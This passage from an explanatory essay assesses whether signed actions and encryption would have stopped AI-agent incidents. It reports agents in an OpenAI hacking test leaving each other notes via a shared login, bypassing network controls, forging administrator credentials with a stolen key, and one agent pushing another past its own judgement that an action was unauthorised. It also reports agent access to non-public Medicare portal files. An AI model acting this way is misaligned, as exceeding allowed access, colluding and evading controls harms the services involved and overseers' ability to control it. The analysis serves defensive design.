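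Signatures on actions would probably have blocked some of the steps. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company had given the agents a shared login for downloading software, and they used this valid login to leave each other notes. A gate that signed downloads but not uploads might have prevented the first message board. If Hugging Face had required a fresh signature from the account owner's own device for every change, the exposed credentials would have been much less useful.

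Other steps would have gone around such a gate. The agents exploited flaws that made Hugging Face's servers run commands while processing data, so those commands didn't need anyone's approval. OpenAI already had controls on outgoing network traffic, but the agents bypassed them through a service that had internet access. Moon and Varshney's proof assumes that no such uncovered route exists.

The agents also obtained a signing key from one of OpenAI's internal services and used it to forge administrator credentials. The key was on a machine they could attack, so they didn't have to break the signature scheme. Wang and colleagues' USB device would have stopped them from copying the key. But such a device signs whatever its computer sends it, so agents who controlled the computer could still have obtained signatures. That is a good reason to keep the signing computer offline, which is practical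 for rules that change once a month but not for thousands of automatic actions a day.

Signatures would probably have slowed the agents down and might have stopped them early, but only if nearly every route out of the test had required a signature. This is hard to arrange for a hacking test, because the agents need to run arbitrary code.

The incident also shows how weak approval can be. One agent paused because it recognised that running code on Hugging Face's systems would be unauthorised. Another agent then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline. An AI that approves other agents' actions could give in to similar pressure. Human judgement had failed earlier without such pressure. On 27 June, an alert led OpenAI's staff to an earlier run of the same test, in which agents were already using the message board, and the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop it.

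### Non-public files on a Medicare portal

In June 2026, non-public files were accessed on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Whether signatures could have protected those files from being read is again an inference, and it depends on how the files were obtained.

If an agent requested the files while working, encrypting its weights would not have stopped it, because it was already running and could send requests. Requiring signatures on payments or changes to records wouldn't have helped either, since reading a file involves neither.

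If the portal gave the files to anyone who knew where to look, checking every file request for an authorised person's signature would have blocked the agent. If the agent had a valid login, the portal would also have needed to limit which files that login could open. The agent's operator could have added its own gate to allow only approved sites and pages, but a rule that approved the whole portal would have let the request through.

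Encrypting the files themselves might have worked better than either measure. If the portal had stored them encrypted with a key that neither it nor the agent held, a mistake in its access rules would have exposed only ciphertext.
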